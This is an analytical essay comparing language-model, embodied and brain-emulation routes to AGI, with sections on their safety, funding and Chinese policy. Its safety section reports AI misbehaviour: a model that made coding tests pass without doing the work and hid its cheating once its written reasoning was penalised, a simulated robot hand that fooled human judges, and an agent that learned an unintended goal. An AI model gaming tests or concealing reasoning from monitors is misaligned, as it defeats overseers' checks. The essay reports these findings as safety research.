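LIBERO and SimplerEnv are other simulated tests of robot arms. Predicting what a scene would look like greatly improved results, even without information about the movements that produced it. Predicting movements made results worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to robots recording their movements in inconsistent ways. One robot's movements may be hard for another to learn from, whereas a video of a drawer opening looks much the same whichever robot opens it, so this result isn't evidence that acting is useless.

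Video training also reduced the robot data UniVLA needed. Using a tenth of the CALVIN demonstrations, it scored 3.19 with video training and 0.15 without.

UniVLA scored 81.7 on a driving benchmark without first being trained on driving videos. The best specialised system in the comparison scored 84.0, human drivers scored 94.8, and a simple program with no cameras scored 65.6. UniVLA's result is respectable given that it used only a front camera, while the competing systems had several cameras and in some cases laser sensors, but it is still well below the human score.

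### What robots get from the web

UniVLA's extra videos came from robotics datasets, so its results don't show how much ordinary internet data would help. In an early test of this in 2023, training on web data helped RT-2 with unfamiliar objects but taught it no new movements.

Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern with π0.5, a model it released in 2025 and tested in homes that were not in the training data. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing household tasks, along with data from other robots and pictures and text from the web. It then trained versions without some of these sources. Removing the web data made no clear difference to whole chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, but it made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar kinds of object when asked. Removing the data from other robots made the robot considerably worse at the chores.

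In late 2025 the company tested whether videos of people could fill this gap. Its researchers made first-person recordings of people doing tasks and added them to a robot model's training data. The videos helped little when the model had trained on only a few kinds of robot data, but after broad robot training they nearly doubled performance in situations that only the videos had covered. By then, the model had presumably learned enough about the robot's body to translate a person's hand movements into the robot's.

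These results indicate that a robot can learn from web data what a jug is and that it holds water, but little about how hard to grip it. Recordings from robots and from people's own viewpoints supply some of the missing information. This favours the claim that a body is a useful source of data over the claim that a system must act to understand. Supporters of embodiment can fairly point out, however, that someone had to act to produce those recordings.

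VLM4VLA, a January 2026 study, points to another bottleneck, the part of a model that processes images. The study put different pretrained vision-language models into the same robot system and found that this part limited performance more than the part that processes language. Starting with a pretrained model worked better than starting from scratch, but a model's scores on general tests poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot.

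### Counting coffee mugs

Leading models also make mistakes about ordinary pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The team grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols.

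That pattern suggests the models often fail before they start reasoning. If a model sees three steaming mugs in a picture of two, thinking for longer won't help. In one example from *Do You See Me* (2025), an earlier benchmark, a model had to count the dots in boxes where a triangle rested on its side. It followed a sensible method but miscounted the dots in one box, so its total was wrong.

The 73% figure doesn't measure how common such mistakes are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to be embarrassing to get wrong and kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also describes significant gains over the previous six months. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people and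 cover skills from reading text to tracking objects. It excludes ambiguous questions so that wrong answers would reflect poor perception and not confusion about the task.

Neither result is much evidence for or against premise 3. People can see whether a mug is steaming without picking it up, and only 16 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam test common sense about physics. A critic could argue that people see well because they grew up moving around and handling things, as the kitten experiment suggests. That might be true, but the exam can't show whether models need such experience too or whether better image encoders or more training pictures would be enough.

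### An experiment that could separate the explanations

When a model gets something wrong about the physical world, it may have lacked the relevant data, misperceived the scene or needed to act. Huang gives an example of missing data when he asks whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass and what would happen if you ran into it. He says that such properties are largely absent from today's training. The miscounted dots are an example of poor perception. The pair of blicket blocks comes closest to requiring action, though a recording of the right test would also solve it.

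Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training a model from scratch on recordings of a simulated kitchen, where they know the exact position and weight of everything. They would find tasks that the model fails, such as predicting whether an unfamiliar jug will spill, and then change one thing at a time.

| Change | What it would mean if the failure disappeared |
|---|---|
| Add recordings of spills, odd jugs and fast pours | The model had lacked data |
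| Replace the picture with an exact description of the scene | The model had perceived the scene badly |
| Let the model choose its own actions, for the same total amount of data | The model had needed to act, or at least to choose what it saw |

The last comparison needs a "follower" model that, like the passive kitten, never chooses an action. It trains on everything the acting model saw and did. If both models had the same starting parameters and training program, they would end up identical, because the calculations don't depend on which model chose the actions. So acting can't give a machine any understanding that training on a complete log couldn't. It can help only by changing which data the machine gets, including data about its own mistakes.

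Those mistakes may matter a great deal. In 2021 Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind ran a version of this experiment on Atari games. One network learned by playing, while another with different starting parameters learned from the first one's games. The passive network usually did far worse, even though the same data had been enough for the active one. It could overestimate the value of a move that the active player rarely made, and it couldn't correct the error by trying the move. This is some of the best evidence for a version of premise 3, but it comes from networks learning to maximise reward. A network that only predicts what happens next may not have the same problem.

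The models in the kitchen experiment would have to start from scratch because a model trained on internet text has already learned a lot about spilled water. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), a group that includes LeCun, have shown that this kind of training is practical. They trained models from scratch on text, video, captioned images and video labelled with actions, so that earlier language training wouldn't affect the results. Adding a model that gathers its own data, and a follower that learns from its log, would turn their setup into a test of premise 3.

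If the follower did as well as the acting model, premise 3 would be wrong, at least for that kitchen, and one fleet of robots could gather experience for every other model. If the follower did worse however much data it received, each model would need its own practice. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with larger models, because if the gap between the two shrinks as models grow, it could disappear at the scale developers use.

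## Which route would be safer, and which should come first?

Someone can doubt that a route will reach AGI and still hope it does, because they expect the result to be safer. Much of the debate about safety is about alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals fit what people want. If a system far more capable than people had the wrong goals, its makers might not be able to stop it. The order also matters, because the first AGI could either help people prepare for later ones or prevent them from preparing.

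### Copying someone with good values

The main attraction of emulation, which Bostrom considered in *Superintelligence*, is that a copied human would start with human motives. Engineers who build an AI from scratch have to work out how to give it a conscience, but a faithful copy of a kind person should already have one. The copy should also be easier to predict, because people know roughly what to expect from other people.

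Supporters therefore propose using emulations as trusted workers during the transition to more powerful AI. A project could emulate a careful safety researcher and set many copies to work on alignment. Byrnes (2023) suggests two further uses in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). Emulations could do the jobs that would otherwise create demand for other kinds of AGI, which would make it easier to ban those other kinds. Researchers might also enhance an emulation into a superintelligence that kept its human values.

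*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that brain emulation would be uneconomical. It estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, assuming that engineers can leave out many weak synapses. The emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The memo projects that 1% of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run only 50 emulations.

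The copy also has to be accurate. Drugs and small genetic differences can change someone's personality and judgement, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like the original person drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has faced. The memo questions whether such a copy would be more trustworthy than a language model, which developers can inspect more easily and will have tested far more.

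In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson analyzed how cheap emulations would change the economy. Employers would copy the most productive workers, so most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Because an employer could always make another copy, wages would fall to about the cost of running an emulation. A typical emulation would think about 1,000 times faster than a person, and the economy would double every month or so. Biological humans couldn't compete for jobs and would have to live on any investments they had.

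Hanson doesn't regard this future as obviously bad, but it shows that human values don't guarantee a good outcome for humans. Competition would also favour people willing to be copied, edited and deleted, and they may not be the most cautious. The memo's costs make Hanson's economy look remote, although they depend on today's chips.

Emulations might also be conscious, in which case one that works for its owner and can't leave would be something like a slave. But if its makers gave it more freedom, they could rely on it less as a tool. Saad (2025) thinks people should consider the moral consequences of how they develop such systems well before the systems exist.

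### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main concern about emulation was that someone would probably build more powerful AI later, because a brain's design limits an emulation in ways that don't limit other AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book, says that emulation may lower the risk of the first transition, but it is unclear whether it lowers the total risk.

Let $e$ be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, $q$ the chance of catastrophe when more powerful AI follows, and $a$ the chance if that AI arrives without emulations. Emulation first is safer only if

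$$1 - (1-e)(1-q) < a$$

If, for illustration, $a$ is 30% and $e$ is 10%, then $q$ has to be below about 22%. Emulations would therefore have to make the later transition considerably safer, for example by solving alignment in the meantime.

Bostrom thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and wants superintelligence neither very soon nor very late. That person would also have to be not too worried about the second transition from emulation to AI, competition among several powers, or AI that borrows from the brain.

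### What a half-finished emulation would give AI developers

Bostrom explained the worry about borrowing in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). He expected brain emulation to produce a distorted, roughly human mind before a faithful one. He thought the work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", or brain-inspired AI, even sooner.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, turns this worry into an argument against the whole research programme. Its author believes superhuman AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, which many AI researchers don't accept. The author thinks the harm comes from the work needed to create a true emulation, and that the emulation itself would be worth its risks because the copied person might become intelligent enough to end the danger.

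That work produces partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of a brain's useful mechanisms without reproducing the whole brain. Examples might be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a working patch of cortex. Researchers will be able to emulate many parts of a brain long before they can emulate a person, because some parts are much harder to measure and model than others. If the partial emulations aren't powerful, the project still has a long way to go. If they are, AI developers can combine them with ordinary training to build something capable that isn't human. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be harmful, and that most projects that make real progress would end up in that range.

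Making an emulation capable is also easier than making it human. Suppose nobody knows how a certain kind of synapse changes over several hours, so the team uses machine learning to find a rule that makes the emulation perform well. The emulation might act like the original person for 30 seconds and then become less like them, because it isn't learning as a person does. The team would have less reason to trust it, and would have shown AI developers how to improve a partial emulation.

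A brain emulation project could try to stay secret until it finished, but it would need many specialists for many years and would have to prevent any leak. It could also leave out long-term learning, the part that AI developers would probably want most. The emulated person would then function for perhaps a minute, and would probably be about as useful as a language model.

One commenter on the post made the good objection that AI companies are increasing their models' capabilities anyway, so ideas from brains hardly matter. The author replied that the plan to use emulations assumes a human brain can do something important that AI can't. If that is true, a nearly successful project will already have put that ability into a computer, and if it is false, the emulation wouldn't have a decisive advantage over AI. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants emulations to overtake AI.

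The same commenter pointed out that researchers can see every activation in a language model and still have no theory of intelligence, so they might not learn much from running an emulation of part of a brain. But developers may not need a theory. The author worries that someone could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex many times and train it.

Suppose, using the earlier illustrative numbers, that completing an emulation project lowers the total risk from 30% to 23.5% (10% for emulations, then 15% for later AI), while stalling halfway raises it to 35%. The project then lowers risk overall only if its chance of finishing is above 43%.

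The author would change position in several circumstances:

- Researchers find a way to jump almost directly to a complete emulation, without useful partial ones along the way.
- An emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, without learning, turns out to be easy to build and already useful.
- AI developers find partial emulations much harder to exploit than the author expects.
- Flourish or another group has already discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms, but hasn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then give away little that was new, and racing to finish it might make sense.

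The author also allows that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, might do more good than harm by itself.

### Mapping drives before learning rules

Byrnes makes the case for connectomics by dividing the brain into two parts. In his theory, the cortex and some other regions run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger and, he thinks, for the social instincts behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, because if they understand the learning algorithms first, they could build a powerful learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

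Byrnes argues that wiring maps favour the safer order. The drives depend on hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would show how each connects. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, like the parameters of a trained model, and gives only indirect evidence about how it learned. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the detailed maps of mammalian brains so far cover only small pieces of cortex and leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

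In a 2026 comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes agreed that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably create dangerous capabilities first. He still wants researchers to have brain maps. He says a few thousand groups of neurons are involved in innate drives, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it wouldn't show which one produces compassion.

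Byrnes and the post disagree mainly about how much risk to accept for progress on alignment. Byrnes expects his preferred project to speed up AGI very slightly, but thinks the knowledge gained would be worth it. The post gives more weight to delaying AGI, and notes that earlier safety researchers made similar trades with bad results. It also suggests that work on drives is safe because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and so won't solve alignment either. Byrnes replies that the bad record of past trades is a reason to examine each new argument carefully, but not to reject them all.

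Byrnes's point about the cortex is convincing, because a wiring map doesn't contain the rules of plasticity. But this weakens another of his arguments, that better maps could let emulation arrive a year or two before other AGI. A team with a complete human map would still need the learning rules, and once it had them, someone could use them to build a different kind of AGI. Byrnes accepts this and says the best realistic outcome is close to a tie, where whether emulations get a head start depends on secrecy and luck.

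### Would the research speed up AI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

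Lower and higher assumptions give a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is a judgement based partly on history. Of the major advances in deep learning that the memo lists, it says neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of neural networks and convolutional networks. The estimate doesn't depend on how long AGI takes, because a longer wait means more AI progress for neuroscience to affect but also more neuroscience spending to dilute the $100 million. The memo calls these figures rough and says Anthropic's Claude helped produce them.

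The estimate also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI about as much as any other dollar of relevant neuroscience, but the argument about partial emulations concerns the unusual project that comes close to succeeding. If $100 million had one chance in 1,000 of bringing AGI forward by five years, the average effect would be only 1.8 days. So the estimate is a good reason not to worry much about a typical grant, but it doesn't show that a nearly successful emulation project would be safe.

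### Zhu's argument for built-in values

Hannas and colleagues report that Zhu Songchun thinks an AGI should be "value-driven" instead of "data-driven". An agent in an open world needs a way to decide what is worth doing, because nobody can give it a complete list of tasks. If it values a clean kitchen and the people in the home, it can wipe up spilled water without being asked.

Zhu expects values to make the agent safer as well as more general. He says people have to trust both a system's abilities and its values, and that trust between people depends on shared values. So his institute's test of general AI scores an agent on basic and advanced values about itself, basic and advanced social values, and group values.

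Language-model developers, by contrast, mostly train their models away from unwanted answers and hope the training carries over to new situations. Hannas and colleagues say these models have no "moral engine". They cite a study in which the same model made very different ethical choices when given the same dilemma in different languages. An agent with stable values might avoid this, but its designers would still have to choose the right values and make sure the agent acted on them.

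Hannas and colleagues also see a political attraction in Zhu's method. Language models are hard to censor because nobody fully understands how they work, and China's leaders fear that large models could undermine their rule. An AGI with the Communist Party's values built in could keep the country competitive and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". This is their interpretation, and in the statements they quote, Zhu talks about reliability, the national economy and people's livelihoods, but not about ideology. Any method that reliably gives an AI values, in China or elsewhere, also gives power to whoever chooses them. With emulation, that power would belong to whoever decides which people to copy.

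### Unwanted goals and falling robots

Many embodied agents learn from reward, and an agent can earn a reward without learning the goal its designers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still good at the game, but it had learned to reach the end instead of the coin.

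The reward can also come from a judge that the agent can fool. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked those in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Zhu could fairly reply that this is why an agent needs values of its own. But if the agent learns those values from reward, they can go wrong in the same way.

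Robots can also hurt people without having a bad goal. In 1979 an industrial robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed a worker, Robert Williams. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. These dangers are serious, but they are usually limited to people nearby, and safety engineers have long experience with dangerous machinery. An agent like TongTong, which exists only in simulation, avoids them, but its goals would still matter if someone later gave it a body or access to the internet.

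### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An information model learns human concepts such as "promise" and "cruelty" without anyone defining them, because it needs them to predict what people write. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses this as an argument against emulation, since researchers can learn about human values from language models and living people without destroying anyone's brain to make a copy. These concepts make it easier to tell a model what people want, but they don't ensure that the model will do it.

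Before releasing a model, developers can also put it in thousands of invented situations, read the reasoning it writes down and examine its internal numbers. In 2025 OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating on coding tasks during training, for example by making the tests pass without doing the work. A second model detected much of the cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers began penalising the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Such checks can catch misbehaviour, but training a model against what they find can make them less informative.

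METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). METR found that the evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. It still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

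This counts against information models, since a model that is safe mainly because it can't do enough harm becomes less safe as it improves. It is much weaker evidence that another route would be safer, because no emulated human or embodied AGI exists to be reviewed in the same way. An emulated person could also lie to examiners, and researchers might have more qualms about testing that person thousands of times.

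### How the order of arrival changes the ranking

If information models reach AGI first, the safety of a finished emulation will matter little during the transition. The LessWrong memo estimates that even with a superintelligence's help, the first human emulation would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year. Neurons for experiments take one to three months to mature, and a team would want to test the whole process on a mouse before scanning a person. By the time an emulation was ready, people would already have made many of the decisions that emulations were meant to help with. Brain research could still contribute knowledge about human drives, which is the part Byrnes cares about most.

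If language models stalled, emulation would have more time and its best chance of coming first. But AI developers would then be looking for whatever their models lacked, and the brain would be an obvious place to look, so partial emulations would also be most valuable to them. If the models turned out to lack physical practice, embodied AI might be the safer route, because companies would have to build and run large numbers of robots, and governments could see them doing it. Governments would get much less warning if the practice took place in simulation.

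Governments could also change the order by halting AI development. According to the memo, this is the best case for emulation but an unlikely one. The memo gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that couldn't be achieved with fewer resources. If they would, it gives a 10% chance that a moratorium would be politically possible, so the chance of both is 1%.

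The moratorium would then need a rule about brain research. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* wants governments to fund emulation once they have banned AGI research. The author replies that emulation research is AGI research, because it could uncover the algorithms that a ban is meant to keep out of use. A rule that allowed maps of the hypothalamus and restricted work on how the cortex learns would fit Byrnes's argument fairly well, but the article's author doubts that funders can reliably tell safe projects from dangerous ones.

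## One route or several: how the choice directs money and research

Funders have to commit money before anyone knows which route will reach AGI. They can put nearly everything into the leading route or reserve some for the others. The better policy depends on how much the leading route could still gain from extra money, and on whether another route could succeed if the leading one failed.

### When it pays to spread the money

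The main argument for funding several routes is that a new one takes time to build. A laboratory can't switch from language models to brain emulation just by moving its budget, because emulation needs microscopes, well-preserved brains and people who know how to trace neurons. If language models stalled, a country that already had a small emulation programme could expand it instead of first having to train staff.

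Hannas and colleagues think a bet on alternatives to language models could pay off as China's bet on solar power did. Early this century the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels, and China now makes at least 75% of them. But solar panels already worked at the time, and the task was to make them cheaper and more efficient, whereas nobody has yet shown that a brain emulation can work.

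The argument for concentrating resources on one route is that one team with all the computing power could train a model that ten teams with a tenth each can't. Developers on the leading route can also adopt ideas from the others, as language-model developers have done with reinforcement learning. Money spent on language models also helps robotics, because robot developers typically build on those models, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Embodied AI* (2025) notes.

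An invented example shows when each policy wins. (Its numbers are an illustration, not estimates for real routes.) A funder has $100 billion to divide between two routes. Route A has a 60% chance of being workable at all, and route B has a 30% chance. If a route is workable, every $20 billion spent on it halves the remaining chance of failure, so the first $20 billion gives a 50% chance of success, the next raises it to 75%, and so on. The overall chance that a route succeeds is

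$$q\,(1 - 2^{-x/h})$$

where $q$ is the chance that the route is workable, $x$ is the money spent on it and $h$ is the amount that halves the chance of failure.

With everything on A, the funder has a 58% chance of success. Moving $20 billion to B lowers A's chance to 56% but gives B a 15% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5625)(1 - 0.15) \approx 0.63$$

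Spreading the money is better because the last $20 billion adds very little to A's chance of success. If it took $100 billion to halve the chance of failure, that $20 billion would still improve A's chances, and concentrating the money would be better.

| Assumptions | Everything on A | $80 billion on A, $20 billion on B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion halves the chance of failure; the routes are independent | 58% | 63% |
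| $100 billion halves the chance of failure; the routes are independent | 30% | 28% |
| $20 billion halves the chance of failure; B is workable only if A is | 58% | 57% |
| $20 billion halves the chance of failure; B is workable only if A isn't | 58% | 71% |

The last two rows show that a second route is a good hedge only if it can work when the first one can't. A robot controlled by a language model is a fairly poor hedge against the failure of language models. Brain emulation is a better hedge because it faces different obstacles, though it may be much less likely to succeed soon.

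The risk of backing a single route also differs between a company and a country. If ten companies each bet everything on a different route, each company has concentrated its money, but the country has spread its bets. The country has a problem only if they all choose the same route. Fletcher and Khan suggest this could happen if a small group of specialists moves between a few leading laboratories, which then adopt similar designs, testing methods and data sources. They present this as a hypothesis, and add that it could steer companies away from new methods that would perform worse at first.

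### What each route gets

Comparisons of AI spending often mix commitments for future decades with money already spent. The difference is large for Anthropic, whose updated share prospectus of November 2026 disclosed $895.4 billion in data-centre commitments through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). That would be about $47 billion a year if spread evenly.

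Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The site estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion.

The commitments are fairly firm. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) described an earlier version of the prospectus, which listed commitments totaling $518 billion. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of these or would have to pay for them regardless of how much computing it used. Such contracts make it expensive to change course if language models disappoint, but not impossible, because robot models and brain emulations could run on many of the same chips.

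Neither a company's accounting loss nor its valuation measures its spending on research. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Those notes became more valuable mainly because the company did. Reports at the time put Anthropic's likely value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

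The best recent figure for embodied AI is the 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) that Chinese companies raised in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in the same six months, although it covers a national industry rather than one company, and start-ups usually take years to spend what they raise.

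Such totals also depend on which companies the analysts count. People's Daily Online's *Money pours into China’s robotics sector as commercialization speeds up* gives 50 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2025, well above the 32.9 billion that Cheng reports for the whole year. The analysts probably defined an embodied AI company differently.

Even a clear definition wouldn't fully separate the routes. When the robot maker Unitree sold shares in August 2026, it planned to spend 2.02 billion yuan of the proceeds on AI models for robots and 1.11 billion on robot bodies, according to Global Times' *Consumer-oriented embodied AI model developer secures 500 million yuan funding in China* (2026). If those models learn mostly from recordings, as many robot models do, much of the money will fund methods from the information-model route.

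Brain emulation is a much smaller field by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. Assuming each of them costs $200,000 a year, the total would be about $100 million. Anthropic spends that much on training, research and internal use about every three days. Some neuroscience also helps emulation without aiming at it, and the LessWrong memo's figures imply about $1.4 billion a year for the relevant kinds. Flourish's $500 million shows that investors will also fund brain-inspired AI.

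| | Future commitments | Money spent or raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information models (Anthropic only) | $895.4 billion through 2045 | $8.95 billion spent on computing in the first half of 2026 | $1.5–2 trillion, according to reports before its listing |
| Embodied AI (Chinese companies) | No comparable total | About $13 billion raised in the first half of 2026 | About $3 billion each for X Square, Galaxea and Spirit AI |
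| Brain emulation (worldwide) | No comparable total | Perhaps $100 million a year, if 500 people cost $200,000 each | No comparable total |

These figures support spreading funding at least a little more widely across the routes. Another $100 million a year might double the work on emulation but would make little difference to a leading language-model company. The benefit would depend on whether emulation can work and whether such a small field could recruit enough qualified people.

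Investors can now back language models for their revenue, without believing that they lead to AGI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because businesses pay for help with software and office work. OpenAI had no such revenue when its founders announced a $1 billion funding commitment in 2015, so the promise of AGI probably did more to attract money then. Fletcher and Khan argue that OpenAI's move to a profit-seeking structure in 2019, together with Microsoft's $1 billion investment, narrowed the routes it was likely to pursue, because investors rewarded products and measurable results.

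### Several routes in Chinese policy

Chinese governments have named alternatives to language models in official plans since at least 2023.

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures on general AI | Four items on large models and one on "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI |
| April 2024 | Three-year plan from Beijing's Haidian District | Research on embodied AI, intended as a platform for the whole country |
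| February 2025 | Beijing action plan for 2025–2027 | A target of a 100-billion-yuan ($13.8 billion) embodied AI industry and about 10,000 robots in use |
| March 2025 | National Government Work Report | A mechanism to increase funding for future industries, including embodied AI |
| October 2025 | Communist Party plenum | Faster development of embodied AI, brain-computer interfaces and other technologies |
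| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Support for embodied AI, and a commitment to explore paths to AGI |

The 2023 measures came out ten days before the conference at which Huang discussed the routes to AGI, so his remarks there can't have prompted them. Huang may have influenced city officials earlier, or he and the officials may both have drawn on ideas already common among Beijing's researchers.

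Four of the five items in that section of the measures were about large models, which shows where the priority lay. Haidian had a similar mix. When it published its plan for embodied AI, the district had about 1,300 AI companies, over 90 of which were developing large models. Beijing's 100 billion yuan is a target for the size of an industry, not a government budget. Officials could get closer to it by counting existing robot companies as embodied AI.

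In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang mentioned embodied intelligence in the Government Work Report for the first time. More than ten provinces and cities had also included embodied intelligence or robots in their own reports, according to TechNode's *Embodied intelligence appears in government work report for the first time* (2025). The national report also supported the extensive use of large models, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025) summarises alongside the new funding mechanism.

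China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the mention takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. That sentence encourages work on multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence, then calls for exploring paths to general AI. By contrast, the plan mentions AI 52 times, as Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by China specialists.

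The English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science instead of AI. The plan also promises new ways to fund "non-consensus projects", which could help researchers whose ideas are unpopular. But it gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes on state projects, which could reduce the variety of the work if most of them choose language models.

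Most of these policies would make sense even if the Chinese government had no interest in AGI. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the government's interest in embodied AI mainly to its wish to strengthen the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and essential services. Growth has been slow, the property market is in crisis and the population has begun to shrink. Xi Jinping also took the 2008 financial crisis as a warning against relying too heavily on finance and other non-physical business.

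The new plan's wording fits this explanation. China Daily (2026) presents embodied AI as one of several future industries in a plan to move inventions from laboratories to factory floors. GMF's *China’s Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that the plan focuses on putting AI to use across the economy.

The language of AGI can still influence where some of the money goes. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems by stages, ending with AGI. Someone applying for a grant can therefore describe a better warehouse robot as a step towards AGI. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, says that another policy's numerical targets for AI adoption signal to officials and companies where to direct their efforts. She adds that local governments short of cash are joining in. If officials reward applicants for using the right vocabulary,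 the number of embodied AI projects can rise faster than the amount of new research.

### The social simulator in Wuhan

The most ambitious project that researchers cite as evidence of an alternative Chinese route is in the inland city of Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two groups in the same technology zone. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, develops a large multimodal model called Zidong Taichu and supplies AI to local industry. The other is an institute that Peking University set up in 2022, with Zhu Songchun as its chief scientist.

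Zhu's institute is extending the idea behind TongTong to a whole city by building a "large-scale social simulator". It combines data about individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people, in which simulated agents interact. Officials could use it to test policies before applying them to the real city. Version 1.0 existed by October 2024, when Zhu said it could provide early warnings and monitor people's movements.

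Hannas, Chang and Chou think the system will learn from the people whose lives it helps to manage, become more intelligent as a result and eventually spread across China. The developers describe the project as general AI, and Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, says it differs fundamentally from models that predict the next token.

The evidence for a national programme is weaker. To show state backing, Hannas, Chang and Chou quote a research guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The passage calls for realistic simulations of environments and agents, but doesn't name the Wuhan project. They also quote a slogan about "serving the whole country" from the group that develops Zidong Taichu. Their better argument is that China commonly tries out technology in one place before using it elsewhere.

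The simulator could be useful for planning and surveillance even if it never became intelligent, so a city might pay for it on those grounds and treat the claims about AGI as a bonus. To judge it as research, outsiders would need to know what it can predict. Forecasting how real residents respond to a new transport policy better than ordinary statistical models do would be good evidence of progress, but producing detailed pictures of simulated people would not be.

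### Does the United States have a monoculture?

The claim that China pursues several routes while the United States has a monoculture comes from researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). William Hannas, the lead author of its January 2025 study, was the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources. Another author, Maximilian Riesenhuber, is a neuroscientist interested in brain-inspired AI. The study recommends more American support for alternatives to language models and closer monitoring of Chinese research through open sources. Both recommendations would help the authors' own fields, which is a reason to check the evidence but not to dismiss it.

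That evidence consists of official documents, statements by leading scientists and a review of papers. For the review, the team searched for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 35 in a CSET database and 43 more on the web, and rejected 15 as off topic. Riesenhuber read the remaining 63 and chose 24 that address problems that keep language models from reaching general intelligence.

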